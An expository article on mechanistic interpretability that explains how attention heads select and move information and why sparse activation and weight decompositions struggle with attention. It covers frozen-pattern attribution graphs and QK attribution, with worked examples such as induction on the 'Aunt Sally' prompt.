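# Attention layers as a test of sparsity in activations and in weights

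## How attention selects and moves information, and where sparsity can be sought

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A language model has millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and computes many more, called activations, on every input. Hardly any of these numbers can be interpreted on its own. Much of the work in the field rests on the hope that networks are sparse, meaning that a network has many simple parts but only a few matter on any one input. Some researchers look for these parts in the activations, and explain what the network does on an input by the few features (directions in the space of activations) that are active on it. Others look in the weights for the few pieces of the weight matrices that the network needs for that input.

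Attention layers are a good test of sparsity in both activations and weights. An attention layer has to select an earlier position in the text and then move information from there to the current position. Moving the information is close to linear, but the selection depends on both positions at once, which causes most of the difficulty.

### The residual stream and a single head

The models in question are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This additive form lets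 researchers attribute parts of the sum to parts of the network. The layers alternate between attention layers, which are the only ones that move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply the same nonlinear function to each position separately.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Standard descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream independently, so it is enough to describe how one head works.

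Take a query position $q$, where the head will write, and a key position $k$ at or before it, from which the head may read. Their residual-stream vectors are $x_q$ and $x_k$. The head multiplies the first by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector and the second by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

$$s(q,k) = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_k$$

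This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_q$ if $x_k$ stays fixed and linear in $x_k$ if $x_q$ does. (Real models also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension and normalise the vectors first. Neither matters much for the argument.) The softmax function then turns all the scores at one query position into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern:

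$$A(q,k) = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s(q,j)}}$$

Finally the head multiplies the vector at each key position by a value matrix $W_V$, takes the weighted sum, and maps the result back into the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{output}(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A(q,k)\, W_O W_V \, x_k$$

The four matrices appear only in two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$ sets where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call it the query-key (QK) circuit. $W_O W_V$, the output-value (OV) circuit, sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Both products have low rank because queries, keys and values have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In the small language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 128. Each product is therefore a 768 by 768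 matrix with rank at most 128, so the head compares and copies only a small part of what the stream holds.

Elhage and colleagues found a mistake in one-layer models that shows how separate selection and movement are. Suppose a head reads the word "keep" from earlier in the sentence and raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The attention pattern depends on both "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), but what the head copies depends only on "keep". The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which nobody writes, and the trained models made such errors.

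The split also has a practical use. Recording the attention patterns on one run of an attention-only model and holding them constant on a second makes the model's output scores a linear function of its input tokens. Later work on tracing circuits adopted this technique, called frozen attention.

The formulas so far leave out word order. Most current models add it with rotary position embeddings, the most common method according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). These rotate successive pairs of coordinates in each query and key vector by angles that grow with the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations remains in the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The QK circuit becomes $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance.

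### Induction, an algorithm that takes two heads

Induction is the standard example of a clever use of attention. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally".

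In its simplest form, the algorithm needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". The head in the later layer, called the induction head, has a QK circuit that gives a high score to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. It therefore attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Its OV circuit copies the identity of that token, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word.

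Elhage and colleagues found this in two-layer models without MLPs, then tested the heads on a string of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with random tokens, yet the heads still attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. When there is no earlier copy, these heads attend to the first token of the text and have little effect.

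The example also shows two ways in which heads can build on each other. When one head moves information that another has already moved, researchers can describe the pair as a single "virtual" head by multiplying the two patterns and the two OV matrices. In induction, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's *key* and changes where the later head attends, so the pair cannot be reduced to a single movement in this way. A researcher who looked only at the induction head's pattern would see that it attended to "Sally", but not that this choice relied on the previous-token head.

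### Sparse parts in the activations

The usual reason given for not reading the coordinates of the residual stream one by one is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines this as the idea that a layer of dimension $n$ may linearly represent many more than $n$ features. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features overlap a little, and the network can tolerate the overlap as long as few of them are active together. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) concludes that the vectors attention heads read may contain features in superposition, which makes it difficult to isolate what passes between positions. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen for other reasons, and the tools researchers use to undo superposition can return readable features even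 where there is no superposition.

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its input is an activation vector $h$ from one position of a finished model, and its output is an attempt to rebuild the same vector. In between it computes a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, z + b'$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the common version, the training loss is the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. A variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only a set number of the largest entries of $z$. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that such methods decompose the activations a network has learned but do not guarantee that the network itself becomes free of superposition.

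An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. Transcoders address this gap. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describes a transcoder as a wider, sparsely active layer that approximates an ordinary MLP layer. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a loss that again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Because each feature reads one direction and writes another, a transcoder bridges the nonlinear step inside the MLP, and researchers can follow effects from feature to feature.

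A cross-layer transcoder goes one step further and lets a feature write to later layers too. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained, features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the rebuilt MLP output at that layer sums the contributions of features from all layers up to it:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

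JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The loss is the sum of the squared errors $\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$ over all layers, plus a penalty. For each feature, the penalty multiplies the activation by the length of the feature's output weights and applies tanh to the result. Since tanh levels off, a further increase in an already strong activation adds little to the penalty, which therefore approximates a count of active features. That count, averaged over inputs, is called L0. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, it was on the order of a hundred features per token position, out of dictionaries of up to 30 million.

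These definitions all involve a single token position. A transcoder reads and writes at the same token, so attention has to move information between tokens.

### Sparse parts in the weights

The other programme leaves the activations as they are and splits up the matrices. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. Any matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways, and the goal is to find a sum in which few pieces are needed on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues liken the result to a singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one parts, with two changes. First, there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to handle superposition.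 Second, training selects the pieces by their effect on the network's final output, using a second network that predicts how necessary each piece is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, a token position needed 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, across the whole model. This number is also an L0, but it is not directly comparable to the L0 of a transcoder, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and a single MLP has two matrices.

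For Bushnaq and colleagues, the main attraction is that the pieces are the network's own parameters. A transcoder is a new function fitted to the original one, and it can be hard to relate back to the original weights. The recipe also applies to any matrix, so it treats $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ the same way as the matrices of an MLP, whereas people who work on activations have struggled to find one method that suits both attention and MLP layers.

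### What makes attention hard for both

Most of the difficulty comes from the formula for the score. Suppose a good dictionary of features lets us write both $x_q$ and $x_k$ as sums of active features. Once the attention pattern is known, movement is easy to handle, because each feature at the key position passes through $W_O W_V$ separately and the contributions add. But the score multiplies the two sums. If a hundred features are active at each position, ten thousand pairs contribute to a single score, and a feature on the key side has no fixed effect, since it may raise the score for one query and lower it for another. Splitting the weights has the same problem, because a piece of $W_Q$ affects the score only through its products with pieces of $W_K$.

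Even a complete account of one score does not explain the attention pattern, because softmax makes positions compete for weight. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.67. If the third score rises from 0 to 3, the first position's weight drops to about 0.24, although its own score has not changed. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes none of the weights. Kamath and colleagues concede that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it passed over the others, and that their method, which breaks down scores, leaves this to manual inspection. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also point out in *HeadVis* that a head can use this competition to implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher. Examining any single pair of positions would not reveal that rule.

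A head may not be the right unit of analysis. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, one head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, but several other heads in that layer also attend to it substantially. A single head can also have several behaviours. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the second half of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776), from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. If behaviours are spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours, the layer has attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions. Usage varies, and Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread over.

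The analogy between heads and neurons is imperfect. A neuron writes in a single direction, so if it has several meanings, other neurons must help to tell them apart. Because a head can write in as many directions as it has dimensions, later layers could separate its three jobs without help from any other head. A head with several behaviours is therefore not proof of superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over heads, but they had no confirmed example from a real language model.

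For any piece of information that moves from one position to another, a decomposition has to explain why the head attended where it did, what it moved, and which heads took part. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, also ask how many dimensions each circuit needs and whether behaviours extend over several layers, but they regard why the head attended where it did as the core of the remaining problem. In their example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the listed answers and copy it. The copying is trivial, and the interesting part is how the model chooses which answer to attend to. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, were still motivated by what they saw as a lack of tools for answering this question.

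## Why attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed

The best-known use of transcoders is the attribution graph, whose edges show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the version built on cross-layer transcoders in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model with 18 layers. Their graphs follow information as attention heads move it from token to token, but they deliberately hold the attention patterns fixed because this makes the rest of the graph exact.

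### From transcoder to graph

The first step replaces the output of every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction of it, while the attention layers run as usual. This replacement model works on any text, but it only roughly matches the original. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its top prediction agreed with the original's on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had picked prompts on which the original was right but not very confident. Reconstruction errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

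The second step removes these errors, but only for one chosen prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also hold constant the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators from the same run. The denominators are the numbers by which the model divides each residual-stream vector before passing it to a layer. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the constants would be wrong for any other prompt.

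The only nonlinearity left is now the threshold at each feature, and everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error constants and the scores (logits) of likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of $s$ changes the input to $t$. To get the virtual weight, take the direction $d_s$ that the source writes, carry it along every route to the target, and measure how much of the result lies along the direction $e_t$ that the target reads. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector as it is, or passes through a head. If the source is at position $k$, the target is at position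 $q$, and the only route between them is a single head $h$, then (leaving out the constant denominators)

$$w_{s \to t} = e_t^\top \, A_h(q,k)\, W_O^h W_V^h \, d_s$$

The full virtual weight sums such terms over all heads, over chains of heads in successive layers, and over each layer to which a cross-layer feature writes. A single backward pass from the target computes all of its incoming edges without listing the routes, with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators.

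The edges into a feature account for its input completely. In the residual stream that a feature reads, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error constant. Each head output, given its pattern, is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier in the network, and these split up in the same way. Repeating this down to the first layer leaves only embeddings, features and errors, each multiplied by fixed matrices. So, constant bias terms aside, the pre-activation $h_t$, which is the number the feature compares with its threshold, is

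$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

This is an exact identity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the same algorithm with a separate transcoder for each layer, notes that the values are exact only given the attention patterns and denominators observed on the prompt.

Holding attention patterns fixed matters because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not appear in the virtual weight. The QK circuit contributes only through the attention weight $A_h(q,k)$, which is fixed before attribution starts. The graph therefore includes effects that pass through OV circuits, but it has no edges showing which features caused a head to attend to position $k$.

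A second gap, which Kamath and colleagues point out, is that an edge between two features adds up the contributions of all heads and chains of heads, so it doesn't show which ones were responsible for it. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a head can attend to two positions with scores of 3 and 0, so softmax gives them weights of 0.953 and 0.047. The value is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so the head's output is 0.953. Two features are active at the first position. The content feature supplies the value of 1 and has no effect on the score. The marker feature matches the query and supplies the whole score of 3, but adds nothing to the value.

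With frozen attention, the content feature gets an edge of 0.953 × 1 = 0.953 and the marker feature gets an edge of zero. The edges add up exactly to the output. But if we delete the marker feature and recompute the attention pattern, both scores are 0 and both weights are 0.5. The output then falls from 0.953 to 0.5, so nearly half of it depended on a feature whose edge was zero.

Letting the gradient pass through softmax, instead of freezing the pattern, can still greatly underestimate the effect of removing a score. While the other score stays at 0, the weight on the first position is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. At $s = 3$ its slope is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Multiplying this slope by the score gives a predicted drop in the output of 3 × 0.045, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the true drop.

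| How credit is assigned | Content feature | Marker feature |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0.953 | 0 |
| Gradient through softmax | 0.953 | 0.14 |
| Deleting the feature and recomputing attention | 0.953 | 0.453 |

The more firmly the head attends, the more the gradient underestimates the marker feature's effect. If the feature supplied a score of 6, the predicted drop would be about 0.015, while the true drop would be almost 0.5. Unfreezing the pattern in this simple way would also mean that the edges no longer sum to the head's output. With a score of 3, the edges would be 0.953 and 0.14, which add up to 1.09, more than the whole output.

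### Saturated softmax and self-repair

The same error shows up in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied ways to find the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour. The reliable way is activation patching, which replaces one part's activation with its value on a different prompt and runs the rest of the model again. Each part needs a separate run, and a large model can have billions of parts on a long prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. In the language model Pythia-12B, it ranked many important queries and keys far too low. For many of these, patching changed the attention weight a lot, which fits the explanation that softmax was saturated, meaning on a flat part of its curve.

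They fix this by recomputing softmax with the new query or key and using gradients only for what comes after it. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It removed most of the false negatives they examined. In the worked example it would give exactly the right answer, because recomputing softmax gives the true change in the weight on the first position, 0.453, and the output is linear in the weights.

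Recomputing softmax does not help when several positions carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If we remove the first position's score, softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it. They call this attention self-repair and compare it to a firing squad of two, where holding back either soldier alone would not save the prisoner. Removing one score at a time therefore makes it look as if neither position affects the output.

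A single formula covers both problems. Write $z$ for the model's output, $s_j$ for the score of position $j$, $A_j$ for its weight, and $g_j$ for the rate at which $z$ rises with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \,(g_j - g_k)$$

The gradient vanishes when one position has nearly all the weight, because every other $A_k$ is close to zero. It also vanishes when the weight is spread over positions with similar contents, because the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero. In the first case, deleting the dominant position's score reveals its importance. In the second, deleting a score reveals its importance only if the other scores are deleted too.

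To measure how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues took the most influential 1 percent of attention weights and looked for patterns in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and all such positions affected the output almost equally. They found such patterns in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on these cut-offs, which they chose only to get a set of cases to plot. More telling evidence is that removing the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

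Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. First, it recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights. At their temperature of 2, the weights in the worked example would become 0.82 and 0.18. More positions then have a noticeable weight, including some with different contents, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Second, GIM holds the normalisation denominators constant, as attribution graphs do. Third, it halves the gradient where the same vector feeds both the query and the key, to correct for double counting. If $x = 3$, $W_Q = 4$ and $W_K = 5$, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, but the uncorrected gradient implies that removing $x$ would lower it by 360.

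On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the selected parts preserve the model's performance. The next best method with results on all tasks averaged 1.56. On multiple-choice questions with the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GIM scored 2.47 and the second-best method scored 1.22. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, GIM scored about the same as the older method.

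It is unclear how much of this comes from treating softmax differently. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately on a related task, rating the importance of input tokens. On yes-or-no questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method with all three changes scored 0.72 at finding the tokens that the prediction depended on. Removing the softmax change left the score at 0.72, while removing either of the other two lowered it to below 0.5. In other tests the softmax change helped somewhat, and in a few cases the method did better without it. The change also assumes that whatever disturbs one attention score disturbs all the scores that could compensate for it, an assumption that Edin and colleagues call naive.

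GIM is at most a partial answer for attribution graphs. It ranks connections between whole heads and MLPs, whereas attribution graphs connect sparse features, and its altered gradients don't add up to the activation they are meant to explain. Compensation also happens between heads, which recomputing one head's softmax cannot account for. To switch off the induction behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

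### Two prompts on which the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they published two. One is the text about Aunt Sally, on which Claude 3.5 Haiku performs induction. The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally", where the name first appears, to the output and to features that make the model produce "Sally". It therefore shows that the model's output was "Sally" because the name was in the text. But it doesn't show why an attention head at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad", which is the whole induction algorithm.

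A graph can show "Aunt" being copied forward to the "Sally" position. But the formula for the edges holds attention patterns fixed, so to the extent that the copied information acts only on the later head's score, no edge leads from it to the output, and it looks irrelevant. It may then be pruned, since pruning discards the nodes with the least influence on the output (typically about nine in ten) to make the graph readable. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this omission could count as a step backwards, since earlier methods had already explained induction in two-layer models.

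With induction, a researcher can at least guess what the graph is missing, but the other example is harder. The model has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", together with a direct path from the token "B" and some features that promote saying "B". These explain how the letter reached the output, but none of them has to do with 1945 being the right year.

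Looking further by hand, the researchers found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They guessed that the final token attends to an option with such a feature, but they could not confirm this from the graph, and they noted that the model might instead use some tag that binds each letter to its answer. A few months later, Kamath and colleagues returned to both prompts with a method that breaks down the attention scores.

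Even a graph that works can have this kind of gap. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three clear paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting the matching letters in the right place. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers hypothesize that it contributed mainly by shaping attention patterns. If so, its influence in the graph is small for the same reason that the marker feature's is zero.

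The standard validation tests could not have caught this omission. To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppress or strengthen features in the original model and see whether later features respond as the edges predict. They hold the attention patterns at their original values during these tests, so the tests, like the graph, miss any effect a feature has by changing those patterns. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. This is good evidence about chains of features under fixed attention, but it does not test the QK circuits. They also point out that direct edges are almost certain to be confirmed in this setting, so the more meaningful check is whether effects carry on correctly to the features after that.

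### Why weights that hold on every prompt also miss attention

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Connections between features that are the same on all prompts might tell a researcher more. Dunefsky points out that if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input, a researcher would also like to know whether English surnames would activate it, and whether Polish surnames always do.

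For two features at the same token, transcoders provide this. The contribution of the first to the second is its activation, which depends on the input, times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the second one reads, which doesn't. With cross-layer transcoders, the fixed part is

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)^\top e_t$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features to which the source writes. Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights.

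A route through attention has no single weight that applies to every prompt. The term $e_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_s$ is the same on every prompt, but its effect is scaled by $A_h(q,k)$, which can be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on the text. A large value of the term means only that the head would strongly affect the target if it attended to the source. The basic global weights leave these terms out. One could list a separate weight for every head, but Ameisen and colleagues argue that the list is of little use without knowing where each head attends on a given prompt, and that it leaves out the combined effects of heads that build on one another.

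Global weights also suffer from interference, in which many large weights connect features that are never active together, so those connections are never used. The researchers reduce this by multiplying each weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This makes the lists of connections much more readable, but it doesn't help with attention, because the adjusted weights still cover only the direct route within one token.

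The approach worked most clearly on addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could restrict it to features active on sums of two numbers below 100. Much of the calculation happens at a single token, the equals sign, after attention has brought the numbers there. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for outputting a number that ends in 5.

### The case for freezing

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed partly to make attribution well defined. In the worked example, the marker feature's share of the output was 0, 0.14 or 0.453 depending on the method, and self-repair can make even the deletion test misleading. With fixed patterns, each source has a single attribution, and the attributions of all sources add up to the quantity being explained. Freezing the patterns also lets researchers first explain what the network does given where its heads attend, and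 then explain why they attend there.

For some behaviours the first part is enough. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs several paths in parallel, some estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which is harder to interpret. This account hardly depends on how the attention heads at the equals sign found the two numbers.

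*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* obtained useful results under the same restriction in the open Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The graph shows that features for "accountant" are already active at "is", where they feed features that promote "an", so the decisive step again takes place within a single token. Deleting such planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold greatly improved models that had failed at it.

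These successes do not show how often frozen attention is harmless. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention patterns were not the interesting part of the computation, and they suspect that attention is central to the computation on a wide variety of other prompts. There is no estimate of the proportion of prompts where this is so.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the restriction to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention patterns and normalisation in models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, also stores the attention patterns and treats them as constants. It leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work, calling this "a separate, harder problem". Ameisen and colleagues had already suggested starting on that problem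 by attributing the attention score to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

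## Explaining attention scores by pairs of sparse features

In July 2025, four months after the first of these graphs, Kamath and colleagues implemented that suggestion in a method called QK attribution. The graph still treats attention patterns as constants, and QK attribution adds a separate explanation of how those patterns arose.

### Multiplying out the score

The method needs a sparse description of the residual stream at both positions, which a sparse autoencoder provides:

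$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $a'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions of those features. The bias $b$ is the same at every position, and the errors $\varepsilon_q$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and multiplying out the formula for the score gives

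$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK}(b + \varepsilon_k) + \sum_j a'_j\,(b+\varepsilon_q)^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + (b+\varepsilon_q)^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_k)$$

Each term in the double sum is the QK attribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score. An attribution is the product of the two features' activations, which depend on the prompt, and the number $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$, which depends only on the weights. We can call this number the pair's interaction. A pair with a negative attribution lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size, put a description next to each feature, and read the list from the top.

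The query-side bias matters more than the key-side bias. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every key position (leaving aside word order and normalisation), so softmax cancels it. But the query-side bias paired with a key feature makes the head attend more to positions where that feature is active, whatever the query is. Two of the case studies below show this effect.

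Since an attribution is a product, deleting either feature in the pair would remove all of it. This makes it awkward to credit single features. We can add up the terms that involve each query feature, and these totals, plus those for the bias and the error, sum to the score. But the key-side totals also sum to the score, so a list of both would count everything twice.

The main practical problem is the number of terms. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs of positions, so with 10,000 pairs of features per score, each head has about 5 billion terms. Nobody can read that many, so researchers also need a way to choose which heads and positions to examine.

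### Finding the heads that carried an edge

An attribution graph should be able to provide this, because its edges already show what moved from one position to another. The difficulty is that so many chains of heads can connect two transcoder features. If every layer has 12 heads, a chain can pass through one of them or skip the layer, so ten layers allow $13^{10}$ chains, or about 138 billion, before we count the positions at which a chain might stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

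Kamath and colleagues avoid chains of heads by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Several heads may still carry an edge in parallel. They tried three ways of placing the features. Two used autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and multi-token transcoders, which are sparse replacements for the attention layer. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until the error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose the third, autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer.

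Using autoencoders on the residual stream gives up the linearity of transcoder graphs. An edge between neighbouring layers runs through the original MLP, so the researchers have to use the MLP's gradient on the given prompt. As with softmax, the gradient at one point may not predict the effect of a large change. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or hold only for that prompt.

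An edge between features in neighbouring layers now has three parts: one that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP, and one that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the attention part is

$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A_h(p_t, p_s)$$

where the sum runs over the heads of that layer. Each term is the loading of one head on the edge. A head has a large loading if it attended strongly from the target's position to the source's, and if its OV circuit turns the direction of the source feature into something close to the direction of the target.

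To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and lists their QK attributions at the edge's two positions. The features that attracted attention appear in this list, which is attached to the edge, but have no edges of their own in the graph. In the earlier worked example, the marker feature would come first in the list for the head that moved the content feature.

Kamath and colleagues hoped that others would extend the open-source tools for drawing attribution graphs to cover attention. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced circuit tracing with attention for Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

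### Induction and opposites

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The largest attributions in these heads corresponded to two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already carried "Aunt" forward to the "Sally" position. Their main feature pairs matched query-side features for first names with key-side features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

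This is looser than textbook induction, in which one head attends to the previous token whatever it is and another matches tokens exactly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least on this prompt, both steps seem to depend on the kind of word at each position.

To test the account, the researchers turned down the features for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally" only where they entered the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the name remained available for copying, but the model stopped performing induction and predicted common aunt names instead. This required steering roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate unless their attention patterns are frozen. Researchers can't identify those other heads from QK attributions on the original run, because the heads only start attending to "Sally" after the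 intervention.

A variant with an aunt called Mary Sue shows that one score can have several independent causes. When the text ends in "Aunt Mary", query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other across the two positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak, but they would be substantial if a single combined query feature were matching a single combined key feature. The head is therefore making at least two separate comparisons, which means that the matrix of attributions has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. Among other things, the query-side bias also interacts with features for names, so these heads attend more to names in general.

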